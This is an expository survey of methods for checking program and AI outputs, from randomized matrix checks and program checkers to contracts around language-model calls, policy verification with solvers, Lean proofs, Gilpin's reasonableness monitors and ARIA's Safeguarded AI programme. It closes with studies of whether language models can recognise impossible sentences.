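A wrong product therefore passes one trial with a probability of at most 1/2, and *k* independent trials with a probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. For 20 trials, that is at most 1 in 1,048,576. The test never rejects a correct product. The 20 trials take 60 million multiplications, 6% of what the school method needs. Faster ways of multiplying matrices exist, but even the best ones need a number of operations that grows faster than *n*². The 1/2ᵏ bound holds whatever mistake the program made, as long as nobody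 chooses *r* until the program has produced its final *C*.

### Program checkers

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, turned this approach into a general theory. Their checkers examine one output at a time, and they may put further questions to the program that produced it. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Manuel Blum's original definition. The checker receives a program *P*, an input *I* and a number *k* that sets the level of confidence. It must meet two conditions:

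- If *P* is correct on every input, the checker returns "correct" with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If *P*'s output for *I* is wrong, the checker returns "buggy" with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

The definition allows either verdict when *P* is right about *I* but wrong about some other input, so the checker may block a correct output from a faulty program.

Kompella and Adleman require a useful checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem. Without this requirement, a checker could meet both conditions by running a correct program for the same problem and comparing the answers, but anyone with such a program would not need *P*.

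The paper's own example is a calculation used in encryption, the remainder when *a*ᵇ is divided by *m*. The checker uses the rule that *a*ᵇ × *a*ᶠ = *a*ᵇ⁺ᶠ. Suppose the program outputs 4 as the remainder when 3⁵ is divided by 7. The checker picks another exponent at random, say 2, and runs the program on 3² and 3⁷. It gets remainders of 2 and 3, both correct. But 4 × 2 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 instead of 3, so at least one of the three answers must be wrong. With the right answer for 3⁵, which is 5, the check succeeds because 5 × 2 = 10 leaves a remainder of 3.

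Like the tests for internal contradiction, checking the rule alone can miss a consistent falsehood. A program that always answers 1 obeys the rule, since 1 × 1 = 1. Kompella and Adleman's checker catches it by also confirming that *a*¹ is *a*. Only one function fits both the rule and this starting value, so a program that satisfies both must be correct. Forecasts and biographies have no rules strong enough for consistency to establish that they are true.

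Checking is harder when the claim is that something does not exist. Two networks are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A program that answers "yes" can prove it by supplying the relabelling. Blum and Kannan found a way to check a "no" without trying every possible relabelling. The checker secretly picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles its labels and has the program identify the original. If the networks are not isomorphic, a correct program can always do this. If they are, the shuffled network could have come from either, so the program can only guess, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row.

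The checker is also a program, so it can contain mistakes. *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* (2004) points out that most checkers take ingenuity and knowledge of the subject to build, and uses formal methods to examine checkers from LEDA, a commercial library of algorithms. It is often feasible to prove a checker correct even when the program it checks is far too complex for such a proof.

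### Program checking for language models

In *Oracle-Checker Scheme for Evaluating a Generative Large Language Model*, Zeng, Wang and Ibbetson (2024) adapted these methods to GPT-3.5. One task was to list the entities in a sentence, such as people and places. Nobody has an exact definition of an entity, so the checker tests whether rewording one entity affects whether the model finds the others. Zeng and colleagues think that it should not if the extraction is good.

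The checker randomly picks two groups of the entities the model listed. It then makes three copies of the sentence. The first copy replaces the entities in one group with synonyms, the second replaces those in the other group, and the third replaces those that belong to exactly one of the groups. The checker then tests whether the model's lists for the three copies satisfy the property. The researchers ran five of these tests on each sentence and asked for every list 11 times, so each verdict took 165 calls to the model. With that many calls, the checker loses the savings in computation that made Freivalds's test attractive.

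The checker accepted 79.5% of 5,000 sentences from a standard dataset, but only 48.4% of 500 sentences from the specification of a computer processor. This suggests it can warn a user that the model is less reliable on unfamiliar material. It was worse at identifying individual mistakes. It accepted 79% of the entities that human annotators had marked, and the published totals imply that it accepted about 60% of the entities they had not marked. It was also lenient, because it counted a test as passed if any combination of the 11 repeated lists satisfied the test.

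The other task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Zeng and colleagues imitated the test for networks. If GPT-3.5's output was yes, the checker searched for a "proof" by matching phrases in one sentence with phrases in the other and using GPT-3.5 to classify each matched pair as equivalent or not. Under the looser of two matching rules, it found proofs for 54% of the sentence pairs that annotators had labelled equivalent, but also for 26% of those they had labelled different. This kind of proof depends on further outputs from the model being checked, unlike a relabelling of a network, which either works or doesn't.

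If GPT-3.5 answered no, the checker had it paraphrase both sentences and looked for a paraphrase that could plausibly have come from either. The checker then asked GPT-3.5 whether that paraphrase meant the same as each original. Two yes answers contradicted the earlier no. Under the looser rule, the checker found a suitable paraphrase for 858 of 1,832 "no" answers and rejected about three in five of them. Repeating the question seemed to reveal much less. When GPT-3.5 was asked about 500 pairs five times each, its answers varied for only 59.

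Some of these rejections may be false. If one network is isomorphic to another, and that one to a third, then all three are isomorphic. Near-equivalence of meaning doesn't carry over like this, because small differences add up. "The firm cut some jobs" is close to "The firm cut jobs", which is close to "The firm cut many jobs", but a careful reader could still deny that "some" means "many". Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that many of the pairs have no definite answer. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, although the problem with near-equivalence would remain.

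### Formats and contracts

The simplest rules for ordinary outputs concern their form. A developer can require, for example, that every reply contain a station, a date and a platform number, in that order and in a fixed notation. A parser, a program that reads text according to a grammar, can then check the reply with little computation.

The developer can also prevent violations with constrained generation. Before the system picks each token, a second program works out which tokens could still lead to a reply in the required format and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If the platform must be a whole number, only digits can follow the label "platform". The finished reply is then certain to be in the required format.

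Forcing an output to fit a format can make its content worse. Suppose a model has no information about a train's platform and assigns most of its probability to "unknown". If the format allows only digits, the system picks a digit anyway, and the passenger gets a made-up platform number that is correctly formatted. The developer can avoid this by allowing "unknown" as a value, but has to foresee the need.

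A contract can cover more than an output's form. In software engineering, a contract is a set of conditions that must hold before and after a component runs. It is usually written {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, which means that if *P* holds before component *C* runs, *Q* holds when it finishes. For a ticketing program, *P* could be that both stations are on the network, and *Q* that the train arrives after it departs.

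Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, puts a contract around each call to a language model. A call goes through these steps:

1. The program checks that the input has the right types.
2. It checks the conditions on the input and can ask the model to repair an input that fails.
3. The model generates an output of the required type.
4. The program checks the conditions on the output. If one fails, it adds the error message to the prompt and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

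The error messages help the model repair its output by identifying the condition it broke. The program keeps earlier messages in the prompt so that the model does not alternate between two mistakes. But repair can also let bad values through. If a contract requires a valid email address and the text contains none, Leoveanu-Condrei's system may fill in a default address that satisfies the condition but doesn't belong to anyone.

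No one can guarantee that a language model will satisfy *Q*, so Leoveanu-Condrei instead uses repeated runs to estimate the probability that it will. To simplify the estimate, he groups the conditions into families and multiplies the families' success rates as if they were independent. With three families that each succeed 90% of the time, this gives 73%. The true figure could be anywhere from 70%, if the failures never coincide, to 90%, if the same difficult inputs cause all of them.

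When every attempt fails, the developer can have the system return a safe default or the raw output. Leoveanu-Condrei chose this design so that a broken contract never stops the system from working. That may suit a program that suggests document titles, but in a program that issues refunds, the raw output would be what the contract was supposed to stop. He also warns that loose contracts guarantee little and overly strict ones make a system brittle, and he has not yet proved that the contract layer itself is correct.

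### Policies translated into logic

Many organisations already have written rules, such as refund terms and staff handbooks. If someone translates the rules into logic, a solver can test whether a model's answer agrees with them. Suppose a company grants parental leave to an employee if and only if the employee works full-time and has at least 12 months' service:

*eligible* ↔ (*full-time* and *months* ≥ 12)

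An employee writes that she has worked full-time for 10 months, and the company's chatbot replies that she is eligible. The solver receives the policy, the facts (*full-time* is true and *months* = 10) and the answer (*eligible* is true). Since 10 is less than 12, the policy implies that she is not eligible. This contradicts the answer, so the checker rejects it.

Now suppose the handbook says only that "full-time employees with at least 12 months' service are eligible". Read literally, this rule runs one way:

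(*full-time* and *months* ≥ 12) → *eligible*

The policy covers people who meet both conditions and leaves everyone else's position open. The solver needs two tests to detect this gap. It adds the answer to the policy and the facts and looks for a contradiction, then does the same with the answer's negation.

| Policy | Months | With "eligible" | With "not eligible" | Verdict on "eligible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
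| **If and only if** | 10 | Contradiction | Consistent | Contradicted |
| **If and only if** | 14 | Consistent | Contradiction | Follows |
| **One way** | 10 | Consistent | Consistent | Neither |
| **One way** | 14 | Consistent | Contradiction | Follows |

For the one-way rule and 10 months, the solver must return "neither". A developer who ran only the first test and accepted any answer that produced no contradiction would accept the chatbot's mistake.

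Most people would read the sentence in the handbook as "if and only if", because a company that granted leave to everybody else would have no reason to mention 12 months. But some rules of the same form mean only "if". "Customers with a receipt can get a refund" may still allow a refund for someone with a bank statement instead. The grammar is the same, so whoever translates the rule has to know how companies usually treat leave and refunds.

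Amazon sells a service that checks answers against policies in this way, called Automated Reasoning checks, and advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". That figure is a best case, and it does not separate false acceptances, false rejections and undecided answers. A company choosing such a service would need all three rates, preferably measured on its own policies.

As with checks for contradiction, the weak point is the translation, and the system has to translate both the policy and each answer. If the chatbot says "you should be fine to apply", a translator has to decide whether that means the employee is eligible or only that nothing stops her from sending in the form.

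### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A small core program, the kernel, verifies that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and the theorems already proved. People can therefore accept a Lean proof from a language model without trusting the model or understanding how it found the proof. They still have to trust the kernel and confirm that the proof adds no axioms of its own and leaves no gaps. Lean permits gaps in unfinished work but flags them.

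An accepted proof guarantees the theorem as formally stated, which may not be what its author meant. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. Suppose someone uses natural numbers for a company's revenue and costs, defines profit as revenue minus costs, and asks for a proof that profit is never negative. Lean will accept a proof, but the theorem doesn't show that the company's revenue covers its costs.

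Contradictory assumptions are even worse, because every conclusion follows from them. For example, a translation error could require a number to be both greater than 5 and less than 3.

*Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence* (Davis, 2023) discusses an early experiment on how often language models translate mathematics faithfully. In 2022 Yuhuai Wu and colleagues had two models, PaLM and Codex, translate competition problems into the notation of Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, and the researchers added the correct answer to problems that asked for a value. They judged 25% of the translations perfect.

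PaLM correctly translated one problem about girls lining up at a school. In rows of eight, seven girls are left over, and the task is to find how many are left over in rows of four. In PaLM's translation, the assumption is that the number of girls, *n*, leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8, and the conclusion is that *n* leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

Wu and colleagues also marked a translation by Codex as correct, but Davis noticed that it is wrong. In the problem, Annie is at the point (6, −20) on a map, Barbara is at (1, 14) and Charlie is at (7/2, 2). Annie and Barbara meet at the closest point that is equally far from both, then walk straight up to Charlie. The problem asks how far up they walk. They meet halfway between their starting points, at (7/2, −3), so the answer is 5. Codex's formal version instead stated that Annie's and Barbara's distances from Charlie add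 up to 5, when they add up to about 34.4.

No sound proof assistant could prove this statement, so the mistake would have caused the right answer to be rejected. A wrong statement that can be proved is more dangerous, because the user gets a certificate for it. The example also shows that people can miss a bad translation even when they are looking for one. The 25% success rate is a poor estimate for current models, which are much better than PaLM and Codex.

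A few precautions can catch unfaithful translations. Someone can test a formal statement on actual numbers, which would have exposed the 34.4 at once. A developer can have several models translate the same sentence and use a solver to check whether the results are logically equivalent, although the models may all mistranslate it in the same way. Anyone who proves a theorem can also try to prove a contradiction from its assumptions, since a theorem that rests on contradictory assumptions is worthless.

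In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with formal proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. To check one of those results, a mathematician has to follow the whole argument, because one wrong step could invalidate it. If Lean has accepted the proof, the mathematician only has to check the final statement and the definitions it uses. This is usually far less work, but it still takes an expert, because a subtly wrong definition can turn a famous open problem into an easy one.

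### Common sense in the translation

Mathematicians at least start from language that is already precise. Davis is interested in problems about ordinary life, where the translator has to supply facts that the text never mentions. One of his examples is about coins:

- George starts with three quarters, a dime and seven pennies, and Harriet with four quarters and four pennies.
- He pays her 31 cents in exact change.
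- She then returns exactly half of her pennies to him.

George starts with 92 cents. He can make 31 cents only with a quarter and six pennies, which leaves him with 61 cents. Harriet now has ten pennies, so she returns five, and George ends up with 66 cents.

The arithmetic is easy, but the translator also has to know that the coins George gives away become Harriet's, so "her pennies" includes the six she has just received. A formalisation that left this out would have Harriet return half of her original four, and a solver would correctly deduce from it that George has 63 cents.

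Another of Davis's problems is to find the depth of the water after someone pours 200 cubic centimetres into a cylinder 8 cm across and lowers in a solid rock cube with sides of 4 cm. The answer is about 5.3 cm, because the cube pushes aside 64 cubic centimetres of water. To derive this, the translator has to state that rock keeps its shape, that water keeps its volume but not its shape, and that the two cannot occupy the same place. Without the last of these, the calculated depth would be about 4 cm.

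Davis reported that no AI system at the end of 2022 could reliably solve elementary problems of this kind. Models have improved enormously since then, so that finding is out of date. His account of what the problems require still holds, whether a person or a machine translates them into mathematics. He observes that putting a real situation into mathematics "generally conceals the commonsense reasoning involved" but doesn't remove the need for it. He doubts that this matters much for proving theorems whose formal statements are already given, but expects it to matter wherever people apply mathematics to the world.

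In a parental leave policy, the formula contains the variable *months*, and someone has to decide which months count. An employee might have spent three of her 12 months on unpaid leave, or have worked for ten years at a company that her employer then bought. Whoever wrote the handbook may never have considered either case, and the solver will apply whatever number it receives.

An organisation can reduce the risk by having someone who knows the policy review its formalisation, which is only necessary when the rules change. Answers are harder to deal with because each one is new and needs its own translation, usually within seconds and by another language model. If that model misreads "my pennies" or "12 months' service" in the same way as the model that wrote the answer, the solver will accept the mistake and produce a proof for it.

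## Can a machine check its outputs against knowledge of the world?

A solver can compare a chatbot's answer with a leave policy because somebody has written the policy down, but no written policy covers everything a self-driving car's cameras might report. If the car's vision system outputs "a mailbox crosses the street", a person rejects the report because they know that mailboxes don't move. An automated checker needs a source for that kind of general knowledge.

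Leilani Gilpin, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a checker for such reports and called it a reasonableness monitor. *Reasonableness Monitors* (Gilpin, 2018) argued that each part of a machine should be able to explain the behaviour of the parts it works with, and that if it can't, either a part or the communication between parts has failed. A monitor examines only a part's outputs, so an engineer can attach one to a neural network that nobody understands or to commercial software whose code is secret.

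### From a description to a verdict

Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, explains the mechanism. The monitor uses ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge that connects words with links such as "is a". It also uses a theory by the AI researcher Roger Schank, which reduces verbs to a few basic actions called conceptual primitives. Gilpin used only the physical ones, such as moving, grasping, ingesting and propelling. The report about the mailbox goes through five steps:

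1. A parser labels the parts of speech and picks out an actor ("a mailbox"), a verb ("crosses") and an object ("the street").
2. The monitor searches ConceptNet for the shortest chain of "is a" links from the verb to a word that stands for a primitive, such as "eat", "grab" or "move". For "cross", this is "move".
3. It looks for links from "mailbox" to a short list of categories, including person, animal, plant, vehicle and object, and finds "object".
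4. It compares the category with the rule for the primitive. People, animals and vehicles can move by themselves, but other objects can't.
5. It returns the verdict "unreasonable" with a justification. For a similar report about a laptop, this was "A laptop is an object that cannot move on its own."

The rule in step 4 is a signature, like the one that allows dogs but not tables to bark. But here the monitor finds the sorts in ConceptNet, so Gilpin didn't have to enter every noun herself.

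If the mailbox is described as crossing the street in a hurricane, the monitor changes the primitive from "move" to "propel". Weather can propel an object, so the verdict becomes "reasonable". Gilpin entered hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods by hand as conditions that can propel objects. Other explanations, such as thieves moving the mailbox on a trolley, would need their own rules.

A second version of the monitor also checks a vehicle's plans against the rules of the road. Gilpin wrote a script that searched the Massachusetts driving manual for sentences with words such as "if" and "because" and turned them into 221 rules, of which she kept 90. Even a correct rule may not apply everywhere. Massachusetts law allows drivers to turn right at a red light, but most junctions in the Boston area forbid it.

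### How often the monitor was right

Gilpin tested the first version on 100 descriptions she had written herself. It rejected 10 of the 50 reasonable descriptions and accepted 8 of the 50 unreasonable ones. At these error rates, most of its rejections would be mistakes if it were checking a system that seldom outputs nonsense.

The parser caused 4 of the 18 errors, and ConceptNet caused the other 14. For example, the monitor accepted "a hamburger crossing the street" because ConceptNet listed a hamburger as a food and food as an animal. Its explanation was "A hamburger is an animal that can move on its own." Gilpin points out that the reasoning is sound but the database is wrong.

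The monitor for vehicle plans correctly judged all 24 test cases, which combined four states of a traffic light, three actions and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. Gilpin notes that this result is unsurprising, because there are few enough combinations for rules to cover them all.

She also asked 100 people recruited online to rate 40 of the explanations from 1 ("not convincing") to 5 ("very convincing"). The average was 3.94. This shows that the explanations are readable and persuasive, but a persuasive explanation can still be wrong. The one about the hamburger has the same form as the correct ones, and readers can tell it is wrong only because it is absurd. A mistake about an unfamiliar machine part would be much harder to notice.

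Gilpin did not test the monitor on captions from a real vision system, and she doubts that it would catch their typical mistakes. The wrong captions usually describe something that could happen but that the picture doesn't show. If a photograph shows a man walking a goat and the caption says "a man walks a dog", the monitor will accept the caption because it never receives the photograph.

### When parts of a machine disagree

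A car has several sources of information about the same stretch of road, so an engineer can compare them. Gilpin's larger system, Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE), puts a monitor around each part of the car. The monitors send their results and the reasons for them to a component called the explanation synthesizer, which determines which parts the car should rely on when their outputs conflict.

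The synthesizer works from a list of priorities: the passengers' safety, their feeling of safety, their comfort, and efficiency. Gilpin implemented only the first. Her rule is that passengers are safe if the car keeps the same speed and direction and there is no threat nearby. An object *x* is a threat under this definition:

*threat*(*x*) ↔ (*moving*(*x*) and *near*(*x*) and *large*(*x*))

Her main example is an accident in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road with a bicycle. According to the preliminary accident report that Gilpin quotes, the car was travelling at 43 miles an hour when its radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with light) detected the pedestrian about 6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. With 1.3 seconds left, it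 determined that emergency braking was necessary, but Uber had disabled computer-controlled emergency braking to reduce erratic driving. The system could not alert the safety driver, who was not paying attention.

Gilpin and her colleagues reconstructed the accident in a driving simulator, and ADE then analysed the recorded data:

- **Vision:** The monitor rejected the output, because nothing in its store of everyday knowledge explained how one thing could be a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It recommended giving the labels less weight.
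- **Lidar:** The monitor accepted the output, a large moving object that the car should avoid.
- **Driving controls:** The monitor accepted the output, which was that the car had been going fast and straight for 10 seconds.

The object the lidar detected was large, moving and near, so it met the definition of a threat. The synthesizer therefore favoured the lidar over the vision system and recommended that the car swerve and slow down, since it was going too fast to stop suddenly.

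In *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, Gilpin reports that three repetitions of the simulation gave consistent results, but all three started from the same prepared inputs. She supplied the changing vision labels herself, and because the simulator could not show a person pushing a bicycle, she altered the lidar data by hand to make the object long enough. She also wrote the rules after the accident, when she knew what they needed to catch. The reconstruction shows that the right rules could have exposed the conflict, but not that anyone would have written them before the accident.

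It also leaves out the problem that led Uber to disable emergency braking. A bus in the next lane is large, moving and near, so it meets the definition of a threat too. A car that swerved away from every such object would be dangerous, and the reconstruction includes no ordinary traffic to show how often this might happen.

Gilpin's other test does measure false alarms. It uses nuScenes, a collection of driving data from Boston and Singapore in which people have labelled the objects. She altered about half the objects in each frame, changing the label of some and the size of others, though never the size by enough to make it obviously wrong. The table gives the averages of ten runs on 18,538 objects.

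| Method | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No synthesizer** | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| **Always prefer one part** | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| **Safety priority** | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The safety priority gave the best results in all three columns. In one frame, a pedestrian relabelled as a traffic cone was too tall for a cone. But about half the objects were correct to begin with, so false alarms on 4.8% of all objects amount to nearly one in ten of the correct ones. One of Gilpin's sample frames has 69 objects. At that rate, an error-free frame with that many objects would produce six or seven false alarms.

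### World model, specification and verifier

Gilpin's rules define what is reasonable but don't predict what will happen next. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

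Suppose an AI system controls the pump on a rainwater tank that waters a garden. The tank holds 100 litres, and the pump sends surplus water to a drain.

- **World model:** Each minute, between 0 and 5 litres of rain flow in, and the pump removes 8 litres if it is on.
- **Specification:** The level never goes above 100 litres.
- **Controller:** Each minute, the system turns the pump on if the level is at least 90 litres and off otherwise.

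The verifier can prove the slightly stronger claim that a water level which starts at or below 95 litres never goes above 95. If the level is below 90, the pump is off and the water rises by at most 5 litres, so it stays below 95. If the level is between 90 and 95, the pump is on and the water falls by at least 3 litres, to 92 or less. These two cases cover every possible pattern of rain within the model, however long the tank operates, so there is no need to simulate each pattern.

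The specification needs as much care as the model. A controller that ran the pump all the time would also prevent the tank from overflowing, but it would leave the garden without water.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research, started a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to develop this approach. According to a notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, the original aim was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped for safety guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

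In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition for £18 million to develop the machine-learning capabilities the gatekeeper needed, and moved the money to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help.

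Nora Ammann then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its main focus. Dalrymple had also lowered his expectations. In January 2026, Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* reported his view that a complete guarantee of reliability might not arrive in time, and that the realistic course was to try to limit the harm.

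Proofs about software used to take a huge amount of work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity proposals, gives the example of seL4, an operating system core whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify. AI can now do part of this work. On a set of 12,504 formal specifications, existing language models wrote programs with machine-checked proofs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27% of the tasks in Lean.

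ARIA wants three to six teams to build security software in eight-week cycles. The teams spend six weeks building the software and proving that it meets its specification, then a separate team spends a week trying to break it, and the last week is for review. The attackers are included because, as ARIA acknowledges, the specification may be incomplete or its assumptions may fail in use.

By mid-2026, the programme and its teams had described mostly tools and preparatory work. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main web page, a project on medicine supply chains had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. In *Safeguarded AI*, Vilkinsons (2026), the head of HASH, the company that leads that project, lists several pieces of supporting software, including an editor for Petri nets (diagrams of processes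 that run at the same time). HASH is also running pilots with industrial partners. But neither account describes a working system with a proved safety guarantee, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page still said that the cybersecurity teams would be named "in the coming months". The programme is due to end in 2027, so it is too early to judge whether the approach works outside software.

### Can video models recognise impossible events?

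Writing a world model by hand is slow, and a model that learned from recordings could cover far more situations. Vilkinsons notes that the revised programme has stepped back from research on learned world models, although HASH continues its own. Systems that process or generate video provide some evidence of how much physics a program can learn from recordings.

In *IntPhys 2* (2025), Bordes, Garrido and colleagues tested whether models could recognize violations of four physical principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and do not pass through each other. They made videos in virtual environments in which objects either obeyed or broke these principles. Most of the models were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing, while people were almost always right.

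Motamed and colleagues tested generation in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). They filmed real events, such as collisions and flowing liquids, gave video generators the start of each video, and compared the continuations with what had happened. The generators did poorly, and the ones that made the most realistic-looking videos were not the most accurate about physics, much as fluent text can make no sense. Both tests used models that are now more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. But they show that an engineer should test a learned model's physics separately before using it as a checker, however convincing its pictures are.

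### When the model of the world is wrong

The proof about the rainwater tank assumes that at most 5 litres flow in each minute. If a storm brings 20 litres a minute, the tank can overflow even with the pump on, although the proof contains no mistake. ConceptNet's entry for food caused the same kind of error on a smaller scale. A verifier cannot find such errors by reasoning more carefully, because its reasoning starts from the model.

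One reply is to restrict the domain until the model is accurate. An engineer could fit the tank with an inlet that physically can't admit more than 5 litres a minute. ARIA moved to cybersecurity for a similar reason, arguing that the possible behaviours of code are bounded and, in principle, "fully characterisable". But the guarantee then covers less. ARIA's call excludes attacks that deceive employees or exploit badly configured systems, and it estimates that attacks on code alone account for only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

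Another reply is to include uncertainty in the model. Ammann wants the programme's models to allow for both known probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. For the tank, the engineer could widen the range of rainfall to between 0 and 20 litres a minute. The verifier would not certify the controller, because the pump removes only 8. This is a useful warning if such storms happen, but if they don't, it is a false rejection that makes somebody buy a bigger pump than they need. The engineer could instead estimate that heavier rain than the tank can handle falls on one day in 1,000, and accept that risk. The guarantee would then depend on the estimate, which a changing climate could make obsolete.

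People can also revise a model when it fails. Gilpin tried this with a robotic car that drove a course marked by cones. A program searched the car's log for repeated errors and turned them into new rules for the monitor. Because an error has to happen more than once before the program adds a rule, this method is unsuitable for errors as serious as a fatal collision.

To catch a faulty model earlier, Ammann proposes checking it against observations while the system runs. A meter on the tank's inlet that reads 7 litres a minute shows at once that the model is wrong, even if the tank is nowhere near full. A backup controller could then take over, as in the designs Ammann describes for physical systems, but it has to act in time. With 95 litres in the tank, 20 flowing in each minute and the pump already on, the tank overflows in 25 seconds.

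## Can a language model judge what makes sense?

Gilpin's monitor accepted a hamburger crossing the street because its database listed food as an animal. Language models learn everyday knowledge from far more text than people could enter into a database by hand, so a developer could use one as the checker instead. The developer could either check the probability that the model assigns to a sentence or ask the model whether the sentence makes sense.

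### The probability of a string

Multiplying the probabilities that a model gives to each token in turn gives the probability of the whole string. The result is usually tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm, which turns the multiplication into a sum. For a string *s* with the tokens *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ, the log-probability is

log P(*s*) = log P(*t*₁) + log P(*t*₂ | *t*₁) + … + log P(*t*ₙ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

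Hu and colleagues apply this to the end of a phrase. They define the surprisal of an ending *c* after an opening *p* as

S(*c* | *p*) = −log P(*c* | *p*)

A high surprisal means the ending is improbable. Suppose a model gives "ice" a probability of 0.2 and "yesterday" a probability of one in a million after "chilling a drink using". With natural logarithms, the surprisals are about 1.6 and 13.8. A checker could reject every ending with a surprisal above some threshold between the two.

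Long endings have a high total surprisal even when they make sense. An ending of three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5 has a total surprisal of 3.7, more than twice that of "ice". Hu and colleagues therefore use the average per token, which is 1.2 here. Later words can also make an odd phrase sensible. "Washing your hair with applause" makes sense if followed by "playing on a speaker in the bathroom", so the researchers put a full stop after each ending when they tested neural models.

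### Impossible or inconceivable?

The endings of "chilling a drink using" belong to a set of 70 items that Hu and colleagues wrote for three experiments. In the first, 149 people in the United States sorted phrases into probable, improbable, impossible and nonsense. The researchers call the last class "inconceivable". In the second, another 50 people used a slider to rate how likely each event was, and the researchers recorded each rating as a number from 0 to 100.

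| Intended class | Example: "baking a cake inside…" | Answers that matched | Most common other answer | Average likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probable** | an oven | 96% | 4% at most | 92.2 |
| **Improbable** | an airfryer | 55% | Probable (36%) | 45.6 |
| **Impossible** | a freezer | 63% | Nonsense (24%) | 5.0 |
| **Inconceivable** | a sigh | 83% | Impossible (16%) | 4.2 |

People recognised nonsense more reliably than impossibility. Before they started, they had read definitions and examples of the four classes and completed eight practice trials correctly. The experiment therefore shows that people can make the distinction when someone explains it, but not that they make it unprompted.

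Hu and colleagues consider two explanations of how people tell improbable, impossible and inconceivable events apart. People may use a single scale of likelihood with thresholds on it, so that an improbable event has a chance of, say, one in a hundred, an impossible one a chance of one in a million, and an inconceivable one a chance of one in a trillion. Or inconceivable events may fail in a different way, like a program that returns an error when asked for the square root of "dog". People rated impossible and inconceivable events as equally unlikely, which counts against the simplest version of the first explanation. But a slider from 0 to 100 can't show the difference between one in a million and one in a trillion, so people might still agree on an order if asked to rank the events.

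The third experiment measured surprisal in five neural language models, three versions of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3. Average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings, and was highest for ungrammatical ones. Each increase was statistically significant, even after adjusting for how common each ending is. The adjustment matters less than it might seem, because the inconceivable endings were more common in ordinary text than the others, which should have lowered their surprisal.

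Hu and colleagues also tested a program that estimates probabilities by counting sequences of words in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens. It did not reliably separate any of the four classes that people had sorted. So the neural models had learned something that does not come from counting phrases. The researchers also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through its training. It first learned to separate ungrammatical endings from the rest, then inconceivable events from impossible ones, and then impossible events from improbable ones.

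These results are averages over 70 items, but a checker has to judge one output at a time. The surprisal of individual impossible and inconceivable endings varied widely, although people rated nearly all of those events close to zero. A model's probabilities also describe text rather than events. As Hu and colleagues point out, "dragon" is a very likely next word after "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing", even though dragons don't exist.

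### Nonsense that stays on topic

Another experiment gave much worse results. Sherlock Holmes advised eliminating the impossible and accepting whatever remains, however improbable. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested whether language models could do the first part. They compared pairs of sentences that differ by one word, and counted a model as correct if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. Here are the endings they used for "The cure for the disease was discovered by the…":

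| Ending | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **doctor** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **patient** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **guest** | Yes | No | No |
| **medication** | No | No | Yes |
| **stamp** | No | No | No |

The sentences that Michaelov and colleagues call impossible are category mistakes, because they all give a lifeless thing a role that only a living thing can fill. The full set had 154 pairs per comparison in English and 57 in Mandarin. Models generally gave "doctor" a higher probability than "medication" or "stamp". But between "guest" and "medication", every model did no better than chance, and on average the models did worse. The models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer".

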